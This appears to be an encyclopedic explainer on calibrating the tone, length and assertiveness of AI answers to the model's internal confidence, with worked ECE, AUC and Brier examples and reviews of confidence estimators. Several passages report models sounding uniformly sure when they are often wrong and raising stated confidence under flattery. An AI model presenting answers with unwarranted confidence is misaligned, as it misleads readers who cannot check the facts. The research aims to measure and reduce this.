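# Matching the style of AI answers to the model's confidence

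## What style matching is and how its success is measured

Style matching means adjusting the length, assertiveness and manner of explanation of an AI answer to match the model's confidence in it. The answers come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People often ask these programs questions because they do not know the answers, so they judge the replies by how they read. This can mislead them, because a model can write a false reply as smoothly as a true one. Style matching tries to fix this through the writing alone. The model uses a confident style where it is probably right and a more tentative one where it may well be wrong, and it does not have to state its uncertainty explicitly.

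Suppose someone asks what year the first Tay Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, collapsed. One answer is, "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879. A violent storm brought it down on the night of 28 December while a passenger train was crossing, and nobody on the train survived. The official inquiry blamed bad design, bad construction and bad maintenance." Another is, "1879, going by the date of the storm." A reader who has never heard of the bridge and cannot look it up will probably assume the long answer came from someone who knows the story, and might give the year a 0.9 chance of being right. The short answer reads like an inference from something half remembered, so the same reader might give it 0.6 and hesitate to repeat it. Both answers give the same year, and neither includes any statement about its reliability. The reader would believe the long answer just as readily if it gave the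 year as 1877 instead.

*Internal confidence* is an estimate of the probability that the model's answer is right, taken from the model's probabilities, its hidden states (the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output) or repeated samples of its answers. *Human confidence* is a reader's estimate of the same probability, based only on the text. The second term comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which illustrates the difference with an invented multiple-choice question in which the model assigns a probability of 0.46 to its chosen option, while a person who reads its explanation but doesn't see that number puts the chance at 0.95.

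### Implicit cues and explicit statements

An *implicit cue* is a feature of the text, such as length, tone or detail, from which readers infer confidence without the text mentioning it. An *explicit uncertainty statement* states confidence in words or numbers, such as "I am not sure", "probably" or "70%". *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) makes much the same distinction, counting numeric scores and phrases like "I'm very sure that" as explicit markers, and an authoritative tone or added background knowledge as implicit ones.

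"I am not sure" counts as explicit, although in conversation it often serves to soften the tone. It claims that the answer's chance of being right is not high, and that claim can be true or false. One can also delete the phrase, or replace it with a rough number, without changing the answer itself. "Probably" and "might" work the same way. Paragraph length is implicit because it doesn't state a probability, though a long wrong answer may still mislead its reader. "Going by the date of the storm" is a borderline case. It names the grounds for an answer and leaves the reader to work out how good they are, so it counts as implicit here, though only just.

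The distinction needs some care because much of the best-known research describes itself in terms of style or language but studies explicit statements of uncertainty. The answers that Steyvers and colleagues fit to the model's confidence open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrite answers with hedging expressions retrieved from a prepared list. Such work directly addresses stated uncertainty, but applying it to tone and length requires further argument.

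*Assertiveness* is how sure a text sounds to its readers, scored from 0 to 1. Inserting "probably" can lower it, and so can removing the detail and the firm tone. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which calls the property decisiveness, scores it using a language model instructed to give "special attention to the usage of any hedging modifiers". Scores from such a judge will presumably respond strongly to an inserted hedge and may hardly change when an explanation is missing.

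Readers also differ in how much confidence they perceive in the same statement, so Yeh and colleagues describe perceived confidence with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean, α/(α+β), is the average perceived confidence, and a larger sum α+β means that readers agree more. With α = 8 and β = 2, the mean is 0.8 and most readers are near it. The mean is also 0.8 with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, but readers are spread towards the two ends of the scale. A style that produces the second pattern conveys the right confidence on average but not to many individual readers.

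### The process in four steps

1. The system estimates internal confidence for the answer it is about to give.
2. A rule, or a trained model, turns that estimate into a style.
3. The model writes the answer in the chosen style, or rewrites a draft, without changing what the answer claims.
4. The reader reads the result and forms an impression of how likely it is to be right.

An early version of this design appears in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020). Their chatbot first produces an ordinary answer. A second component, the calibrator, estimates the probability that this answer is right, without access to the correct one. Another model, trained to control how confident its wording sounds, then rewrites the answer to match that probability, as in "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles." A draft is hard to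 avoid when the estimate concerns a particular answer, because the answer has to exist before anyone can estimate its chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues likewise prompt the model once for the answer and its probability and again for the explanation.

Training can combine the first three steps. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues train a model using a *simulated listener*, a second model that stands in for a human reader and accepts or rejects each answer. Other training may make style match internal confidence less closely. *Preference training* moves a model towards answers that human raters prefer, or that a reward model fitted to their choices scores highly, and raters may like a confident answer for reasons unrelated to its truth.

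One can check the process at two points. The first check is for *faithful calibration*, which is agreement between how sure the text sounds (the output of step 3) and the model's internal confidence (the output of step 1), whether or not the answer is right. If a model's internal confidence is 0.9 and its text sounds 0.9 sure, the text passes this check even if such answers are right only six times in ten. (Yeh and colleagues instead use "faithfulness" to mean how little the truth would surprise someone who had taken the text at face value.) The second check, which is the one that matters to a reader, comes after step 4 and compares human confidence with the truth.

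### Calibration and discrimination

Human confidence can agree with the truth in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated or perceived probabilities match how often answers are right. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a review of methods for studying how well people judge their own performance, gives the example of a weather forecaster whose average predicted chance of rain, say 60%, matches the share of days on which it rains. *Discrimination* is how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

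The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts the N answers into M bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin, conf(Bₘ), with the share of right answers in it, acc(Bₘ):

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in the bin. A lower ECE is better, and 0 is perfect. Because of the absolute value, ECE does not distinguish too much confidence from too little.

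For discrimination the usual measure is the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers write as AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With N₊ right answers, N₋ wrong ones, and confidences Cᵢ and Cⱼ:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{+}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{-}}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(C_i>C_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(C_i=C_j)\Bigr]$$

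The symbol **1**(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a score of 1 is a perfect ranking. Steyvers and colleagues print the formula without the second term, so ties get no credit. The half-credit for ties matters because readers who use only one or two levels of confidence produce many ties.

Suppose six of ten answers are right. The first reader finds them all equally convincing and gives each a confidence of 0.9. All ten fall into one bin, with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0.3. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Every pair is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUC is 12/24, or 0.5.

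The second reader gives 0.8 to five answers, of which four are right, and 0.4 to the other five, of which two are right. In the upper bin the accuracy is 4/5 and in the lower bin 2/5. Both match the confidence exactly, and the ECE is 0. As for the 24 pairs:

- In 4 × 3 = 12 pairs the right answer has 0.8 and the wrong one 0.4, which earns 12 points.
- In 4 × 1 = 4 pairs both have 0.8, and in 2 × 3 = 6 pairs both have 0.4. These ten ties earn 5 points.
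- In 2 × 1 = 2 pairs the wrong answer has the higher confidence, which earns nothing.

The AUC is 17/24, or about 0.71. This reader is perfectly calibrated but still places one wrong answer in the upper group and two right answers in the lower group.

Confidence scores can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Fleming and Lau describe a person who gives 90% to every right judgment and 80% to every wrong one while being right 60% of the time. Applied to ten answers, that is an AUC of 1 with an ECE of 0.38, a larger calibration error than the first reader's. AUC depends on the order of the scores, not their size. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an example with three scores, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, where only the last belongs to a wrong answer. The AUC is 1, and it stays 1 if all three scores shrink to below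 0.01 in the same order.

The *perception gap* is how much worse human confidence does on these measures than the model's internal confidence. It has two parts. The calibration gap is human ECE minus the model's ECE, and the discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus human AUC. Steyvers and colleagues found both gaps in their experiments. In the example, suppose the second reader's numbers are the model's internal confidence, and the model writes all ten answers in the same firm style, which leaves its audience in the first reader's position. The calibration gap is then 0.3 and the discrimination gap is about 0.21. If the model instead wrote five answers firmly and five tentatively, and readers took the two styles to mean 0.8 and 0.4, both gaps would close.

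### Why a uniformly humbler style is not enough

A simpler remedy would be to make every answer sound less confident. If the first reader's confidence dropped from 0.9 to 0.6 for all ten answers, the ECE would fall from 0.3 to 0. The reader still couldn't tell which four answers were wrong, so the AUC would still be 0.5. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, mention this degenerate case as a reason to report both measures.

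Let h be the function that maps a reader's old confidence in an answer to the new, lower one, and suppose that h is strictly increasing, so it preserves order and creates no ties. Then Cᵢ > Cⱼ exactly when h(Cᵢ) > h(Cⱼ), so every term in the AUC sum keeps its value and the AUC cannot change. *proxymate* (2026) states this as a proposition about recalibrating any score. ECE can change because it depends on the confidence values themselves, which h may move closer to the true frequencies.

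The table shows the effects of such changes for both readers. It also includes the Brier score because that score reflects both properties. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to all | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 to all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
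| 0.95 to the better five, 0.75 to the rest | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 0.70 and 0.50 (each lowered by 0.25) | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Fleming and Lau give a decomposition of the Brier score that accounts for the last column. The score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a term for resolution, which measures how well the reader sorts right and wrong answers into groups with different success rates. With six of ten answers right, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The reader who gives 0.9 to everything has a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 and a resolution of zero. Giving every answer 0.6 would remove the penalty and bring the score down to 0.24. To get below that, the reader has to tell some answers from others, and the groups at 0.8 and 0.4 have a resolution of 0.04.

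The argument has two exceptions. First, a style so cautious that every answer reads as a guess makes h flat, merging levels that the reader used to distinguish. The new ties usually lower the AUC, and they raise it only if the reader had been ranking the merged answers backwards. Second, readers may react unevenly, in which case no single function h describes the change. For example, a modest tone might prompt someone who knows a little about the subject to examine the content more closely and catch a few errors. That improvement would come from the reader's own knowledge, which the person in the Tay Bridge example does not have.

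For such a reader, discrimination requires that the text carry information about whether the answer is right. Srey and colleagues prove a bound that makes this exact for any continuous score:

$$\left|\mathrm{AUC}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{I}{2p(1-p)}}$$

Here p is the share of right answers and I is the mutual information between the score and correctness, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The bound is intended for computed uncertainty scores but applies equally to human confidence. A uniformly firm or humble style contributes nothing to I, and one that varies with the model's internal confidence can contribute at most the information which that confidence contains. So a reader guided only by style cannot, on average, sort right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own estimate does, provided that higher estimates go with higher accuracy.

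## Estimating how likely the answer is to be right

Style matching needs a good estimate of the model's internal confidence. Researchers obtain one in five main ways, which differ in the access they require to the model and in how many extra times they run it. Each produces a number for the system's own use, which the system may then express through implicit cues or an explicit statement. A number that the model itself reports also counts as internal, provided the system deletes it before the reader sees the answer.

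### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. In a multiple-choice test, the simplest estimate comes from the step at which the model writes the letter of its chosen option. If zⱼ is the score of option j and the model chose option k, its confidence is

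$$C=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the listed options only. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.36 to A, 0.10 to B, 0.03 to C and 0.01 to D, and the other half goes to tokens such as "The" that would begin a sentence. Normalising over the four letters gives A a confidence of 0.36/0.50, or 0.72. This takes no extra run, because the model computes these numbers anyway. It does take access to them, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, point out that most commercial interfaces to frontier models do not offer it.

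Free text has no fixed list of options. One can instead measure the entropy at each position l, where pₗ(v) is the probability of token v:

$$H_l=-\sum_{v} p_l(v)\log p_l(v)$$

The entropy is near 0 when one token has almost all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) tested this measure on twelve open-weight models (which anyone can download and inspect) answering questions about images. The highest entropy in a short answer gave an AUC of only 0.62. The models had written their answers at a low temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, so most entropies were close to 0. A second run at a higher temperature, used only for the estimate, raised the AUC to 0.75.

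Token entropy also mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. A model may assign a high probability to one year but split that probability between "1879" and "In 1879". The problem is worse for longer answers, because their truth depends very little on any one token.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced another estimator, P(true), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In the version Seifi and colleagues use, the system shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. It then reads the probabilities of the two letters and normalises them as above. P(true) is the normalised probability of (A).

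This turns an answer of any length into a question with two options. It needs token probabilities and one extra run, which is short because the model only writes one letter. Larger models do it better, with the average AUC rising from 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters to 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion. The raw values were still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.25.

### Agreement among repeated samples

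Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question several times, at a temperature that lets the replies vary, and calculate the share that agree with the answer. If seven of ten replies date the fall of the Tay Bridge to 1879, two to 1877 and one to 1880, the answer 1879 gets a confidence of 0.7. This method needs only the text of the replies, so it works with closed models, but ten samples require ten extra runs.

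Counting matches fails when replies give the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), sorts the replies by meaning first. A second model checks whether two replies imply each other, and if they do, both go into the same cluster. The entropy over the clusters is then

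$$SE=-\sum_{k}\hat p(C_k)\log \hat p(C_k)$$

Here p̂(Cₖ) is the probability of cluster k, estimated from the token probabilities of its replies or, with a closed model, from its share of the samples. The Tay Bridge replies have a semantic entropy of 0.80 with natural logarithms, and ten identical replies would have 0. The entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so it is 0.80 whether the model answers 1879 or 1880. To set the style of one answer, the system still has to convert the entropy into a probability that this answer is right.

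In tests by Seifi and colleagues, the ten samples for a multiple-choice question fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 clusters on average, which leaves little to rank by. Models can also repeat the same mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three extra replies to each of 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong, and for four of them all three extra replies supported the wrong answer. The same happened for two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors.

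Disagreement among a model's answers doesn't always point to an error either. A model asked to name a desert animal may give ten different replies and be right each time. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) rewrote 539 questions so that each had a version with one right answer, a version with several, and an ambiguous version. They tested 16 estimators on five models, scoring each by how much answer quality improves when the system withholds the least confident answers (0 is no better than chance, 1 is ideal). All 16 did worse on the questions with several right answers. Semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and self-reported confidence from 0.61 to 0.26. Mixing in ambiguous questions also lowered every score. A system that matches its style to such an estimate may therefore write tentatively about something the model knows well, just because the question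 has several right answers.

### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. To train one, researchers collect many answers, mark each as right or wrong, and store the hidden states that went with it. In the simplest case the probe computes

$$C=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where h is the hidden state, w and b are the values learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A trained probe needs no extra runs of the model, but it does need access to the model's internals and a supply of marked answers. The attraction is that, as *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work, hidden states can contain signs of truthfulness that the generated text does not express.

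On long outputs the results have been modest. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected 347,496 reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The traces came from six open-weight models and covered fields including medicine, finance, law and mathematics. The best method based on hidden states reached an AUC of 0.659. A text classifier that read the trace without access to the model did slightly better, at 0.672. More elaborate probes did not reliably beat simple ones, so the researchers suspected that the hidden states they used, one for each stretch of reasoning, contained little more useful information.

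*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports higher figures, 0.81 for a probe and 0.78 for a classifier that used only features of the text, but the margin is similarly narrow. Much of what a probe detects thus seems to be visible in the text, at least to a trained classifier.

### A number that the model reports

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model for a confidence number along with its answer. This adds only a few tokens and works with any model and any length of answer, but open-weight models often do it badly. In tests by Seifi and colleagues, about 81% of the readable replies contained the highest possible confidence rating, whether or not the answer was right.

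Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested how closely the confidence a model states follows its internal probabilities. They asked 30 models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, and compared each rating with the normalised probability of the chosen option. When they averaged both measures over all the questions in each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation between them was 0.48. Across individual questions within a combination, the average correlation was only 0.135. The second figure matters more for style matching, because the style has to change from one answer to the next.

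The main reason seems to be that the reported numbers and the probabilities varied too little. Smaller models often reported 8 or 10 for everything, while the probabilities of larger instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) clustered near 1. The numbers that instruction-tuned models reported were also worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29, against 0.19 for models without that training. Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the reported confidence and weakened its link with the probabilities.

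The study covers only explicit numbers, not tone or length. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the probabilities, which can also be miscalibrated, as the truth.

Two newer models did much better on the small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. The confidence each model reported had an AUC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among three extra replies. These values are very uncertain because the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively. The reported confidence also depended on how the request was phrased. When the researchers kept each answer fixed and asked in equivalent ways whether it was correct, the reported confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers.

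A model's reported confidence is more useful when the system can compare it with past results. The method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* stores earlier tasks with the confidence the model reported and whether it succeeded. For a new task, it finds the 50 records most similar in subject and reported confidence, and calculates their success rate. It then shows the model these records, asks for a revised confidence, and averages that with the success rate. If a model reports 0.9 but succeeded in only 30 of the 50 similar cases, and then revises its confidence to 0.7, the result is 0.65. The method was tested on nine benchmarks with four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 23 of 24 comparisons, it distinguished correct from incorrect answers at least as well as measuring agreement among ten samples, while generating the answer only once. It depends on someone having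 graded the earlier tasks.

### How well the estimators discriminate

Seifi and colleagues compare compute and lengths most directly. The table gives average AUCs over their twelve models, and the number of runs includes the one that produces the answer.

| Estimator | Runs | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported number | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Highest token entropy, low temperature | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
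| Highest token entropy, higher temperature | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Kernel language entropy refines semantic entropy by using degrees of similarity between samples instead of separate clusters. For most purposes P(true) looks like the better choice, since it comes close on long answers with a fraction of the computation and outperforms the sampling methods in the largest models. The researchers also tested a combination of token entropy for answers of up to five words, P(true) for longer ones, and an extra run in which the model may reply "UNKNOWN". It reached 0.81, 0.79 and 0.74 with three runs in all.

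Even so, these estimators miss many errors. If a system is allowed to be wrong in at most 20% of the answers it gives, the best single estimator lets it answer 36% of the questions that call for long answers. An estimator that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would let it answer 70%.

AUCs from different studies are hard to compare, partly because the marking of answers contains errors. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if a random share p of the marks is wrong, the measured AUC becomes

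$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{measured}}=(1-2p)\,\mathrm{AUC}+p$$

If one in ten answers is marked incorrectly, an estimator with a true AUC of 0.90 appears to score 0.82. Random marking errors lower the scores of all good estimators in the same way, but systematic errors can change which estimator looks best. In one set of tests, answer length alone ranked among the top three of 14 measures in 31% of cases, rising to 56% with the marking method most favourable to it.

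### Three estimators on the same reasoning traces

Any measurement of faithful calibration depends heavily on the method for estimating internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* shows this by applying three estimators to the same traces. It splits each trace into steps and scores every step.

- **RCC** averages the probabilities of the tokens in a step, using hidden states to select those that connect with the step before. It then mixes the result with the confidence carried over from earlier steps, at weights of 0.4 and 0.6.
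- **DeepConf** looks at the five likeliest tokens at each position and averages their negative log-probabilities. When one token dominates, the other four have tiny probabilities, so the average is high. The researchers divided it by 8 and capped it at 1.
- **Sampling consistency** restarts the model just before a step, draws ten continuations, and takes the share that agree with the original step. With up to 20 steps per trace, that can mean 200 extra continuations.

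The study tested seven models, including three reasoning models: the full DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version trained on its output, and QwQ-32B. The other four were a Llama and a Qwen model, each with and without additional training on reasoning traces. The five datasets covered olympiad mathematics (AIME), expert questions from many fields (HLE), graduate-level science (SuperGPQA), law (LegalBench) and multi-step puzzles in story form (MuSR). The instructions for scoring assertiveness emphasize hedging words, so the results concern explicit statements of uncertainty more than implicit cues.

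These are the averages for the smaller DeepSeek model:

| Dataset | Accuracy | RCC | DeepConf | Sampling | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| LegalBench | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| MuSR | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| HLE | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The model is far more confident in mathematics than in law as measured by DeepConf, but about equally confident in both as measured by sampling. It is right more often in law. On HLE, all three confidence estimates are at least ten times the model's accuracy.

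For a step with assertiveness D and internal confidence C, the faithfulness score is 1 − |D − C|, which the researchers averaged over the range of confidence that the model uses. Reasoning models mostly scored between 0.64 and 0.78. The smaller DeepSeek model scored higher than QwQ-32B under RCC and DeepConf but lower under sampling, so the ranking of models depends on the estimator. The score can also be high when tone does not follow confidence. If internal confidence varied evenly between 0.6 and 0.9 and every text sounded 0.75 sure, the score would be 0.925. Rank correlations are more informative about whether tone follows confidence, and over whole traces, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf and only 0.10 with sampling consistency.

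Training on reasoning traces did not by itself make tone more faithful. On SuperGPQA, the Llama model's assertiveness dropped from 0.80 to 0.46 after such training, while its RCC confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The Qwen model changed in the same direction. Both models hesitated and corrected themselves more in their traces, but their internal confidence did not fall to match. This comparison covers only mathematics and science, and it leaves out accuracy, so the added hesitation may have matched the answers' accuracy better than the internal estimates did. It also concerns the tone of the traces, which some readers don't see because they are shown only the final answer.

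### One score for many claims

Most of these estimators give one number per answer, but a long answer contains many claims. Suppose a short biography contains five claims with independent errors, four with a 0.95 chance of being right and one with a 0.4 chance. The average is 0.84, while the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁴ × 0.4, or about 0.33. Neither number identifies the doubtful claim, so a system that uses the average would write the whole biography confidently, and one that uses the joint probability would write all of it tentatively.

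The usual tests hide this problem because they mark a long answer as either right or wrong. Seifi and colleagues acknowledge that one false claim may cause the whole answer to count as wrong. A finer approach splits the answer into claims and scores each one. With sampling, this need not multiply the computation, because one can check every claim against the same ten alternative answers.

There is little evidence on how well claim-by-claim confidence scores work on the latest models. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. When the claims were checked against Wikipedia, 83 were supported, five were false and 12 could not be settled. Average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the false ones. The scores separated supported from false claims with an AUC of 0.88, but that figure rests on only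 five false claims, one of which had a confidence of at least 0.90.

Style matching adds a difficulty because a fuller explanation contains more claims. For the long answer about the Tay Bridge, the system may have estimated a 0.9 chance that the year is right, but that estimate does not cover the storm, the lack of survivors or the findings of the inquiry. If the model adds these details because it is confident about the year, the reader may assume it is equally confident about them.

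## Tone and manner of explanation

An estimate of a model's internal confidence helps readers only if the text reflects it. Tone is an obvious way to do this, because people already use it to show how sure they are. Words such as "definitely" and "perhaps" express degrees of confidence explicitly, while flat assertion, cited evidence and emphatic language do so implicitly. Researchers have mostly studied the explicit words, which are easier to count and replace.

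### Scoring assertiveness

Any score for assertiveness has to start from how texts sound to people. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) reports ratings by three expert coders and eleven others of 800 texts, drawn equally from persuasive arguments, newspaper comments, Reddit debates, scientific communication and a language model's assessments of political claims. Individual coders' ratings correlated with the average rating at about 0.7, so people broadly agree on which texts sound surer but can still differ considerably over any one text. The researchers then trained GPT-4o to predict the ratings. Its mean squared error was less than half that of earlier methods, one of which only looked for particular words. Its scores also correlated strongly with other people's ratings of a separate set of texts.

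A cheaper method is to instruct a language model to act as the judge. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability that someone would assign to it after reading only the answer. This is very close to human confidence, except that a model (Gemini Ultra) reads the answer. The instructions include scored examples. An answer that begins "I think" gets 0.8, and one that names two possible episodes of a television series gets 0.5 for each. To check the judge, Yona and colleagues inserted a phrase such as "highly likely" into each of 100 answers. The average scores for the phrases generally agreed with the probabilities that people had assigned to them in a survey.

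The same instructions did less well in a larger test. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected five ratings, from 0 to 100, for each of 10,000 sentences written to express different levels of confidence. They kept 1,622 for testing. With GPT-5 as the judge, the mean squared error was 278, or a typical error of about 17 points. A small model had a mean squared error of 51, or about 7 points, but it had the advantage of being trained on human ratings from the same survey.

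The test also makes readers look more alike than they are. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the mean for the intended level of confidence, which left about 12,800 of the 50,000 ratings. They acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% confidence to one reader and 70% to another.

Neither check reveals much about texts without hedges. Yona and colleagues put a probability phrase into every answer they checked, and only 64 of the 1,622 test sentences were meant to express high confidence. A judge that looks for hedging words will probably give similar scores, close to 1, to a full account of the Tay Bridge disaster and a bare "1879", and so miss the implicit cues. The scorer that Ghafouri and colleagues trained should be better at this, because its raters judged many kinds of text for their overall force. But a newspaper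 comment can score highly because its writer holds a strong opinion, which is different from being sure of a fact.

### The faithful calibration score

Yona and colleagues also introduced the usual score for faithful calibration. If an answer makes n claims, and claim i has assertiveness Dᵢ and internal confidence Cᵢ, the score is

$$F=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|D_i-C_i|$$

The formula for a single claim is 1 − |D − C|, the same as for a step in a reasoning trace. The researchers estimated C by drawing 20 more answers to the same question and taking the share that did not contradict the original answer.

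Suppose a model replies, "I think the Tay Bridge fell in 1879", and 14 of the 20 further answers are consistent with that, so C is 0.7. If the judge gives the wording a D of 0.8, F is 0.9. Without "I think", D would be 1 and F would fall to 0.7. The score penalises excessive caution in the same way as excessive firmness, so "I really have no idea, maybe 1879" might get a D of 0.2, which makes F 0.5.

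A simple average of F over many answers depends heavily on how often the model is confident. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins of equal width by internal confidence, average F within each bin, and then average the K bins that contain answers:

$$\mathrm{cMFG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{j\in B_k}F_j$$

cMFG stands for conditional mean faithful generation. Suppose a model writes 100 answers without hedging, 90 with an internal confidence (C) of 0.95 and ten with 0.25. Since D is always 1, each answer's F equals its C. The simple average of F is 0.88, which looks good, but the cMFG gives the two confidence levels equal weight and is (0.95 + 0.25)/2, or 0.60. If the model now hedges the ten doubtful answers so that their D is 0.35, their F rises to 0.90. The simple average rises only to 0.945, while the cMFG rises to 0.925.

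A model that always sounds certain gets a cMFG of 0.5 when its confidence covers all ten bins, and Yona and colleagues use that value as their baseline. This baseline is low, since a model that always sounded 0.5 sure would get 0.75, while the best result in their tests was 0.70.

There is also disagreement about whether tone should match internal confidence, since readers care about the truth. Yona and colleagues give two reasons for preferring internal confidence. First, a model that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones could only match the truth by hedging everything equally, but its own uncertainty is in principle always available. Second, a model that has learned a conspiracy theory may be very confident of a false claim, so a hedge would misrepresent its internal state. The first reason is practical and fairly convincing. The second concerns honesty, but a reader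 who wants the right answer would still be better off with the hedge.

### How well tone follows confidence

By default, models have tended to answer everything in the same firm tone. Yona and colleagues asked five GPT and Gemini models two sets of factual questions, with a plain instruction to answer in one sentence. The models' cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. None of the models expressed any uncertainty, although even the most confident one had an average internal confidence of only about 0.8 on the harder set.

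Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. They asked short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and converted the wording of each answer into a confidence score. The AUC of these scores was 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 mini reached 0.76, perhaps partly because refusals to answer counted as zero confidence, but its AUC was only 0.54 and 0.57 on two other question sets.

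Both studies concern explicit statements. Their scoring methods give unhedged answers nearly the same score, and ties pull the AUC towards 0.5. The answers may still have differed in detail or manner in ways these methods could not detect.

Ghafouri and colleagues come closer to measuring tone as a whole, because they scored the assertiveness of a model's explanations of whether political statements were true. The statements came from LIAR, a collection of about 12,800 assessed by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. People's ratings of assertiveness correlated only weakly with the model's internal confidence, and the automatic scores correlated even more weakly. The explanations sounded far too sure when internal confidence was low, but any uniformly firm tone would produce that result, so the weak correlations are more informative. Because the ratings and scores cover wording and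 manner together, they cannot show whether the implicit cues alone follow confidence any better.

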